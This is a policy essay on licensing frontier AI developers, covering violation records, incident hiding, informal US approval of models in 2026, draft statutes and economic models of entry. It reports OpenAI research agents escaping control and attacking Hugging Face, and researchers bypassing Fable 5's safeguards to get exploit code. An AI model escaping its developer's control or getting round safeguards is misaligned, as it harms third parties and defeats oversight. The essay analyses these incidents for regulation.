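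Nobody knows the real percentages for frontier AI. Perhaps five to ten American companies are at the frontier, too few to estimate the percentages from experience, and refusing one could remove a tenth or more of the industry. The calculation is therefore a reason to be cautious about automatic refusals, but not a way to score applicants.

### What should count as a violation

The Hugging Face attack happened, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation and issued a subpoena in August 2026, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for information and doesn't establish a violation. Refusing a license because of one would be unfair, since any state's attorney general could then block a company by asking for documents.

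California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing the state's investigation. No court has ruled on these allegations. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

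Under the securities rule, the lawsuit wouldn't count unless it ended in one of the listed orders. An examiner with a contracting officer's discretion could consider the attack before the lawsuit ended. The second approach is better for AI because a lawsuit can take years, and a developer may release several generations of models in that time. The examiner would still have to establish the facts independently, instead of treating the complaint as evidence, and let the company answer.

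California is suing OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to all kinds of business. A judgment against the company might not count if a licensing statute considered only violations of AI laws. The statute should therefore consider any violation that bears on safety, including violations of laws on computer security and on deceiving customers or investigators.

The number of violations can be almost arbitrary too. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court found 80 violations by each, the penalty would be $400,000. If it instead counted each of a million misled users as a violation by each defendant, the penalty for the same conduct would be $5 billion. An examiner would learn more from what happened than from the number of violations or the fine.

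Incidents that broke no law are also relevant. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other cases of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies. This partly supports OpenAI's reply, because if every applicant has had incidents, having had one doesn't help an examiner tell safe companies from unsafe ones.

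AI companies may differ in how quickly they notice an incident and how they respond. OpenAI did badly at noticing, since it says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. It responded better, bringing in outside reviewers and saying it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). An examiner should check whether it did slow development and overhaul those systems.

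The record also has to cover work inside the company. The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a record limited to commercial products would leave out one of the most serious AI incidents so far.

### New companies and renamed ones

A new company's lack of violations isn't evidence that it is safe, because it has no history. In the illustrative calculation, a company with a clean record has a 7% chance of being unsafe. If new companies are about as safe as others on average, the authority should assume a 10% chance for a company with no history.

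An AI licensing authority can learn more from the managers' histories. British financial firms must ask a candidate's previous employers for references covering the past six years, and the authority could do the same for the accountable executive and the director of safety. It could also start new companies on a provisional license, with a limit on training compute and more frequent inspections, much as trainees can work a reactor's controls while a licensed operator watches. The limit would have to rise fairly quickly, because a startup that can't train a competitive model will have trouble raising money.

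Some companies that appear new are old ones that changed their names. Willkie's *California sues 23andMe for cybersecurity deficiencies linked to 2023 data breach* (2026) reports that California sued Chrome Holding Co. in 2026 over a 2023 data breach that affected nearly 7 million people. Chrome Holding was the genetic testing company 23andMe until 2025, when it changed its name after selling its business in bankruptcy to a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder. If violations stayed with the legal entity, the shell company would keep the record, and the business and its co-founder would start again with no violations on record.

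The case also shows that a short look-back period, such as three years from the breach, could easily run out before a court reached a decision. The period should start with the final decision, although the authority should give less weight to old conduct if the company has changed since.

Aviation law deals well with companies that lose their certificate and return under a new name. Under the certification rules on eCFR, the FAA may refuse to certify an airline if one of its key managers or main owners held a similar position at an airline whose certificate was revoked, and that person "materially contributed" to the revocation. The rule applies even while the revocation is under way, so managers can't avoid it by leaving early. An AI version should also cover anyone who buys a banned developer's weights, because the same dangerous model could otherwise return under a new owner. The "materially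 contributed" condition is important in a field with so few experts. Without it, hundreds of engineers might be unable to find work because of decisions they had no part in.

### The incentive to hide incidents

Using incidents against applicants gives companies a reason to hide them. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the complaint puts the number of publicly disclosed incidents at 27. An examiner who relied on public information would have known about roughly a third of them. The gap doesn't prove concealment, since companies needn't publish every minor incident.

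Hiding violations also makes the records of other companies less informative. Suppose the unsafe companies in the illustrative calculation hid half their violations and the safe ones hid none. Recorded violations would then belong to 20 unsafe companies and the same 90 safe ones. A company with a recorded violation would have an 18% chance of being unsafe, and one with a clean record would have a 9% chance, which is barely better than knowing nothing about its record. Refusing licenses to companies with recorded violations would mostly penalize safe companies that had hidden nothing.

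Outside investigators feel some of this pressure too. METR acknowledges that it knew its findings might discourage developers from inviting researchers in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its judgment calls, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI also limited the dates METR could investigate and could redact non-public information. One LessWrong commenter suggests that the law should require independent investigations of incidents above a certain severity, which would remove the need for an invitation.

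Aviation deals with smaller incidents through protected reporting. American pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within 10 days, the FAA generally won't fine them or suspend their certificate. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot with another violation in the past five years can't use it. For AI, similar protection could cover an agent's failed attempt to escape its test environment, but it shouldn't cover a successful attack on another company.

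A company that could lose its license over an incident also needs a reason to report it. If it cares only about the expected penalty, it will report when:

penalty for a hidden incident > penalty for a reported one ÷ chance of discovery

If the authority discovers a quarter of hidden incidents, and a reported one leads to a three-month suspension, the penalty for hiding one must be worse than a 12-month suspension to give companies a reason to report. Revoking a license is close to the harshest penalty the authority can impose on a company, so it can't also revoke licenses for incidents that companies report promptly, except perhaps the very worst. Heavy personal penalties, such as the ten-year industry ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, make it similarly difficult to give managers a reason to report.

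The authority can also improve the chance of discovering violations. Employees often know about incidents long before officials do, and California's SB 53 already protects some people who report catastrophic risks. The Chinese draft lets anyone complain to the AI office about unlawful work. Federal contracting law goes further by letting the government debar a contractor just because its managers knowingly failed to disclose credible evidence of certain crimes.

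The commenter's model for compulsory investigations is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The board can't punish anyone, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so that people will speak more freely. Much of that benefit would be lost if every finding by an AI investigator went into a violation record. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the investigator's conclusions about the causes of an incident out of the licensing decision, but to penalize a company in that decision if it doesn't carry out the recommended repairs.

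## Government approval without a licensing law in the United States

No American statute requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model. But in June 2026 the federal government forced one company to withdraw its newest models and asked another to hold back a launch. Both companies then waited for officials to let them go ahead.

### The order of June 2

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organizations, mainly for defense. President Trump responded by signing an executive order on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which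 models count as "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and choose those partners together with officials. The 30 days would end whether or not the government had finished testing, so officials could not stop a release by failing to reply.

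Because the test is secret, a developer can't tell on its own whether its model is covered. That is tolerable while joining is optional, but it would be a serious defect in a licensing law, where a wrong guess could be a crime.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This means only that the section creates no new licensing power, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already had. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if the government imposed such a requirement.

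The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the order stops short of licensing and could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

Legal commentators disagreed about what was wrong with the order. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, approved of the framework but thought it should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. A statute could address both complaints by making the review mandatory and giving companies a way to contest it.

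### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received an export control directive to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not give specific details of the government's concern.

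An export rule could affect customers inside the United States because American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, wherever it happens. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The NSA was one of the users affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

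The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

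The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let about 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. On June 30 the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had promised to give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, to assign staff and computing power to government testing, and to report serious bypasses quickly. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a much shorter official explanation,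 which referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that a product reaches people who should not have it.

The directive began as a recall because Fable 5 was already on sale. It then worked like model approval, because Anthropic could not offer the model normally until officials agreed, and the model would have stayed offline if they had not responded. Anthropic says the government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but this cooperation did not protect the company from the directive.

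Anthropic might have had a good case against the controls in court. At the time, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat selling computing power over the internet as an export, and Fable 5's users receive answers, not the model weights. But Anthropic complied, and the controls lasted only 18 days, which left little time to test the argument.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

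OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models on June 26, the day the government partly cleared Mythos 5. It had planned to open them to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default, according to Nextgov.

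PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported in late June that some people in the industry missed the Biden administration's approach. President Biden's reporting rules had not made companies wait for a response from the government.

The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the administration did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested Fable 5 before its release. If companies can no longer share models with foreign governments for testing, they will lose access to some of the most experienced testers outside the United States.

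The secrecy also affects companies differently. An established developer with staff in Washington can ask officials what they expect, while a startup may not know that officials expect anything until it has trained a covered model. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for information about the framework (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). A group of organizations made a similar request in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules.

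### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they break into computers unexpectedly
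- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it notes that Congress might later turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

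The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the president's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they planned to introduce the technical controls by December 31, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold the board committee's first review by then.

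These promises cover some of what a licensing authority would examine, such as staff, outside checks and technical controls. But each company writes its own minimum standards, and no official decides whether they are good enough. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on December 31, receive a damning report a year later and still have met every deadline. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

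### What happens to a company that refuses

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the think tank Center for American Progress, also by Adam Conner, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. The government now sets the standards for powerful models, influences who gets them early and decides when the public can have them. In Conner's view, the export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer, which made the framework "voluntary" in name only. The administration says developers can choose whether to take part.

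One way to judge the dispute is to ask what a company that refused would face under each measure.

| Measure | What the government wants | If the company refuses | If officials never reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | Early access to covered models | No penalty | The company can release the model |
| June 12 export controls | No access for foreign nationals without a license | Fines, and up to 20 years in prison for willful violations | The ban continues |
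| GPT-5.6 request | A launch limited to selected partners | No penalty for the refusal itself, but a risk of export controls | A full launch is legal but carries the same risk |
| August framework | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| September Accord | Controls, audits and board oversight | No penalty in the Accord | Work continues |

Only the export controls had the legal effect of a license requirement, and they applied to two models for 18 days. The GPT-5.6 request had no such effect, but OpenAI had good reason to treat it as if it did. Its broad launch came 12 days late, while Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days. If each day cost the same, waiting would be cheaper whenever:

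chance of export controls after a refusal > 12 ÷ 19 = 63%

However, withdrawing a product that customers already depend on is worse than launching it late. If a day offline did three times as much harm as a day's delay (an invented figure), the chance would need to be only 21%. On June 26, OpenAI could not know how long a delay or a withdrawal would last, but it had just seen a competitor's main product go offline overnight.

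Conner is therefore right that the government was in practice approving models in June and July, at least for two of the leading developers. There is less support for Conner's claim that the administration punishes companies that don't comply with its requests. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch, and there is no public evidence that it had refused a request to delay. The Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" in a dispute over its refusal to relax limits on military uses of its models. Anthropic calls the designation retaliation, and a federal judge blocked parts of it in March. It is hard to tell whether the same dispute influenced the export controls, which is one problem with approving models in secret.

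It is also unclear whether the approvals of June and July became a permanent system, since that depends on the unpublished framework. The government examined particular models and their safeguards, not Anthropic's finances or its managers' records, so none of this was company licensing.

### What a statute would add

The informal process was fast. Anthropic waited 18 days and OpenAI 12. Mitt Romney's 2024 bill would have allowed 90 days for a review, and the Chinese draft about ten weeks for a permit. But neither company knew how long it would wait. A statute could set a deadline and specify whether the company may go ahead if the government misses it.

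Published criteria would probably have helped Anthropic more. There was no agreed standard for how serious a bypass has to be before the government acts. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same things. A regulator could use a scale like this, but the companies shouldn't set the score at which it may intervene.

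Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models to do well on a published hacking test. A statute could make the criteria public but keep the test questions secret, as schools do with exams.

Written reasons would let outsiders check whether the government treats competitors alike. Anthropic says OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, could do what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report. The government may have had a good reason to act against only one of the two, but the June 12 letter did not give it. The Center for American Progress worries about worse, hypothetical cases, such as the president approving a company in which the president's family has invested while holding back its competitor, or the Republican Party getting early access before an election while the Democratic Party gets none. Such favoritism would be hard to detect if the process were secret and the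 government had no duty to give reasons.

The largest gap is the lack of an appeal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. Romney's bill included an appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that it may have been right about Mythos. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

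### Speech and due process

Even a statute would have to comply with the Constitution. Courts applying the First Amendment are especially skeptical of rules that require permission before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must act within a short, fixed time and must go to court to stop a film, and that the court must decide promptly.

These protections apply only if releasing a model counts as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require an export license to publish the source code of encryption software. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights in the same way. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to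 Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing of weights should include First Amendment protections. That is sensible, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole scheme years after it began. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models with published weights.

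The objection is probably strongest for published weights and weaker for a service such as Fable 5, where the government can argue that it is regulating a tool for breaking into computers. It would also be very strong if officials required changes to the political content of a model's answers before release, which the Center for American Progress fears they could do in secret.

A government request can be unconstitutional even if it is called voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable and mentioned possible prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship because the distributors reasonably understood the advice as a threat. OpenAI could have made a similar argument about GPT-5.6, but it would first have had to show that launching a model is speech.

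Due process also protects companies, whether or not a model is speech. The Fifth Amendment normally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government takes its property. In emergencies the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as when the Supreme Court let Chicago seize rotten poultry in 1908. This exception would easily cover a model that was helping someone attack a power grid, but it would fit less well for a bypass that, by Anthropic's account, exposed minor flaws.

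National security doesn't remove the right to a hearing. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The court said Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. Anthropic at first received some verbal evidence and a letter without details, although it later reviewed the Amazon report with the government. If the controls had lasted for months without a proper explanation, Anthropic might have had a strong claim.

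### Two drafts that would let the government block models

After the June directive, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process. Politico published the company's draft of such a law on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The Commerce Department could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would have to prove its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

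Under this draft, the government almost certainly could not have stopped Fable 5 on the evidence Anthropic describes. That might be the right result, but the word "imminent" could also keep the government from blocking much more dangerous models. A terrorist group might need a year to make a weapon with a model's help, so the harm would not be imminent when the developer published the weights, and blocking the model after that would do little good.

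Safety advocates also objected to the draft's treatment of outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department without having to meet any standard. The FRONTIER Act would license these evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

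The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on this point was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. That revision would not by itself set standards for evaluators or make a dangerous model easier to block.

Three senators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a different bill in September. Its text was not public, so *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes its terms from a Reuters report. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators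 had not settled how far this power would go.

The two drafts differ in who has to go to court, which affects whether the model can be sold while the judge decides. Under the Senate draft, the model would presumably stay off the market unless the developer won or the judge suspended the block. Under Anthropic's draft, it could stay on sale unless the government won or obtained an emergency order. The Senate approach is safer when a developer is about to publish weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Anthropic's is closer to what *Freedman* requires, so it would be easier to defend if courts decide that releasing a model is speech. Congress could combine the two by letting the government block a model for a short period, such as two weeks, and requiring the government to persuade a judge within that time.

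Both drafts would give the government a veto, while the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make developers wait for permission. A veto is useful only if officials know enough about a model before its release. The Senate negotiators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

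## How strict entry rules should be

A licensing authority can wrongly admit an unsafe company or wrongly refuse a safe one. Stricter rules reduce wrongful admissions but increase wrongful refusals, and only better evidence about the applicants can reduce both.

If officials license a company that then causes a disaster, people will ask who approved it. If they refuse a safe company, nobody will miss the drug that its model would have helped to discover. This pushes officials toward refusing, while lobbying by rich applicants pushes them toward approving. A law could partly protect officials from both pressures by specifying how to weigh mistaken approvals against mistaken refusals.

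### A rule for admitting applicants

Suppose a safe company brings society a benefit B, and an unsafe one causes an expected loss L. If p is the chance that an applicant is unsafe, a license does more good than harm on average when:

(1 − p) × B > p × L

which is the same as:

p < B ÷ (B + L)

In an invented example, if B is $1 billion and L is $20 billion, the limit is 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%. The authority should then license an applicant only if its chance of being unsafe is below 4.8%. An unsafe company would have that L if, for example, it had a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe.

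In the illustrative calculation for violation records, 60 of the 870 companies with clean records (6.9%) were unsafe. That is above the limit, so the authority should refuse an applicant whose only evidence of safety is a clean record. If the authority adds a safety test that 95% of safe companies and 30% of unsafe ones pass, about 770 safe companies and 18 unsafe ones would pass. An applicant with a clean record that passes the test would then have a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, and the authority should license it.

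Licensing all 870 companies would cost society $390 billion on balance, and refusing them all would bring no net gain or loss. Licensing only those that pass would bring a net gain of about $410 billion, even though the authority would admit 18 unsafe companies and refuse about 40 safe ones.

The answer depends heavily on L, as the table shows for a B of $1 billion.

| Expected loss from an unsafe company | Highest acceptable risk | Clean record only (6.9%) | Clean record and one test passed (2.3%) | Clean record and two tests passed (0.7%) |
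|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 16.7% | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| $20 billion | 4.8% | Refuse | Admit | Admit |
| $50 billion | 2.0% | Refuse | Refuse | Admit |
| $200 billion | 0.5% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Two people can therefore agree on how good an applicant's safety work is but disagree about whether to license the applicant, because they expect different losses. The last column also assumes that a company that fooled the first test is no more likely than others to fool the second.

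The rule is more lenient than an automatic ban toward companies with a violation. Such a company has a 31% chance of being unsafe before testing, which falls to 12% if it passes one test and 4.2% if it passes two. If L is $20 billion, the authority should require more evidence from this company than from others, and license it if the evidence is good enough.

B is hard to define. It should include only what the company adds to what other companies already offer, so a fifth chatbot much like the first four may add little. But a new competitor can also lower prices and find faults in its rivals' products, and these benefits don't appear in its own accounts. Much of the dispute about competition is about how large these benefits are.

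### When buyers can't judge quality

Many markets don't need entry rules because buyers avoid bad sellers. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Leland examined what happens when buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones.

Suppose a town has equal numbers of bad, fair and good surgeons. An operation is worth $2,000 to a patient if the surgeon is bad, $6,000 if fair and $10,000 if good. In the same time, the surgeons could earn $1,000, $3,000 and $7,000 respectively in other work. Patients can't tell the surgeons apart, so they pay the average value, $6,000. The good surgeons can earn $7,000 elsewhere, so they leave. Only the bad and fair surgeons remain, and the average value drops to $4,000.

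If the town bans the bad surgeons, the average rises to $8,000 and the good surgeons come back. For one surgeon of each kind, the total gain over their other work rises from $4,000 to $6,000 per operation. The ban loses some value, since even a bad operation was worth more than the surgeon's other work, but the return of the good surgeons more than makes up for it.

If the good surgeons write the standard, they gain by excluding the fair surgeons too. The price rises to $10,000 and each good surgeon gains $3,000 instead of $1,000, but the total gain falls from $6,000 to $3,000. In Leland's model, the profession acts as a group and profits from the higher price that comes with a smaller supply, but there too a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high.

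Even the first half of the argument has limits. Metzger reworked the model in a paper for the US Federal Trade Commission and found that a minimum standard may help or harm, so buyers' ignorance alone doesn't justify one. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland accepted that certification would probably be better than licensing even where licensing helps. Certification shows buyers which sellers meet the standard but still lets them choose a cheaper one that doesn't.

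For advanced AI, certification is a weak substitute for licensing. Leland's patients bear the harm of a bad operation themselves, but most victims of an engineered virus or an attack on a power grid would never have bought the AI model involved. A customer who knew how dangerous an AI model was might still buy it if it was cheap and the danger fell on others. The case for a compulsory standard is therefore stronger for AI than in Leland's model, at least for harm to outsiders.

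His warning about who sets the standard also applies here, but the companies' incentive is reversed. AI companies that write rules only for themselves have a reason to keep them easy. If the same rules decided who could enter the market, the companies would have a reason to make them expensive to meet, especially where they had already paid. An authority should be suspicious of a requirement that every existing developer already meets but no newcomer could afford.

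### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives an argument for having fewer developers. It models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much safety work to do. Safety work slows a team down, so the winner is the team whose skill minus safety level is highest. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

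The simplest case to work out is one in which skill also lies between 0 and 1, the teams know one another's skill, and each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The most skilled team can then afford only as much safety as its lead over the second. With n teams, that lead averages 1 ÷ (n + 1), so:

average chance of disaster = n ÷ (n + 1)

This is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The percentages follow from the assumptions and aren't forecasts. They rise because, with more teams, the second is likely to be closer to the first, which leaves the leader less time for safety.

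More competitors don't always make the race more dangerous. In the model, an extra team can make it a little safer if each team knows only its own skill and cares little about losing, because the winner is likely to be more skilled and can be more cautious without losing its lead. Teams in the model also take more risks when they know more about one another's progress, which is awkward for disclosure laws.

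A strict license could reduce the number of teams. Whether that would help depends on how closely real AI development resembles the race in the model. The model has one prize and a single race, and extra teams only add pressure. In the real market, several companies sell competing AI systems, and a company in second place can still earn billions. Competitors also find flaws in one another's systems and publish safety research. But some developers believe that the first company to automate AI research will gain a lasting lead, and the model describes how they might behave.

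Even if the race is realistic, excluding teams is a clumsy way to slow it. A license can instead require the same minimum safety from every team. If no team may go below a safety level of 0.9, the chance of disaster is at most 10% however many teams compete, because no team can gain by cutting safety further. A minimum works only if the authority can measure safety and every serious competitor needs the license. A foreign developer outside the system could still win by being careless, and would be more likely to do so if the minimum slowed only the licensed companies.

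### The argument for proof before entry

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes that a high-risk AI system be illegal until its provider has justified it by showing that it is secure, accurate, appropriate, free of discrimination and open to correction. The paper is mainly about uses such as credit scoring, hiring and face recognition, and its proposal would build on European data protection law and the EU's AI Act.

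Supporters of licensing argue partly that penalties come too late, that companies can treat small fines as a cost of doing business, and that regulators usually have far fewer resources than the companies they supervise. A license makes the company do the work of proving its case, and the fee can help fund the regulator.

They also describe a problem for regulators who act late. Once a product is popular, both leaving it on sale and withdrawing it can hurt people. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority took action against Replika, a chatbot that many people used as a companion, and then against ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but they point out that some users had come to depend on the services and suffered when they lost them. Business customers of Fable 5 were in much the same position when it was suddenly withdrawn in June 2026.

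This is a good argument for examining a product before release, but a license doesn't remove the trap. An authority may discover a danger two years after it licensed a company, when customers depend on its models even more. It will then hesitate to revoke the license for the same reason it would have hesitated to ban an unlicensed product. A strict entry test makes this less likely, and a license could require the company to have a plan for moving customers elsewhere.

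A licensing authority can allow some uses of a technology and refuse others, instead of banning it outright. Malgieri and Pasquale cite research using Microsoft's search engine data, which found that people who had searched for information about Parkinson's disease tended to have tiny tremors in their mouse movements. An authority could let doctors use this method for early diagnosis but refuse it to an insurer or employer that wanted to avoid people likely to become ill. Similarly, it might license a model with advanced knowledge of viruses for vaccine laboratories but not for the general public.

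These requirements are harder to defend as an entry test for general-purpose models. An examiner can check whether a credit score uses religion, but can't list every purpose people will use a chatbot for, or judge whether each is "appropriate". A standard that vague would let the authority refuse almost anyone, and nobody could measure how many refusals were wrong.

### Competition and capture

Zhang (2024) argues in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* that a license for chatbots is unnecessary because companies already want to avoid offensive, biased or false answers, which would drive customers to competitors. A license would keep many newcomers out, leaving customers with fewer alternatives. Heavy regulation could also make chatbots so cautious that they mostly apologize instead of answering.

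Zhang's argument about what chatbots tell their users is fairly convincing. It doesn't extend to catastrophic risks, because companies lose business to competitors only over things their customers notice and dislike. Zhang accepts that governments may need to set limits where a company's commercial interests differ from the public's, and they differ when a customer wants help making a weapon. A license that required tests for a few severe dangers and left ordinary answers to the market would avoid most of Zhang's objections.

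Some barrier would remain, because an application costs about as much for a small company as for a large one. If applying cost $10 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue, and one with $50 million would spend 20%.

Having few developers affects more than prices. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, warns that when thousands of products use one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can attack all of them. The developers of the few surviving models would also have great influence over what people may say to a chatbot and what opinions they hear from it.

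Hiring is another of their examples. Suppose ten employers use unrelated screening tools, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of good candidates. The chance that all ten reject the same good candidate is 0.2^10, or about one in 10 million. If all ten use the same tool and the candidate sends the same application to each, the chance is 20%. (The percentages are invented, and real tools would make some of the same mistakes.)

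Training costs already limit the frontier to a few companies, so only the concentration that a license added would count against it. A narrow license would not cover smaller models, which employers could use to build screening tools. But the objection is strong if the license covers models trained with 10^25 operations, because training at that scale is getting cheaper and many more companies could enter the market if they didn't need a license.

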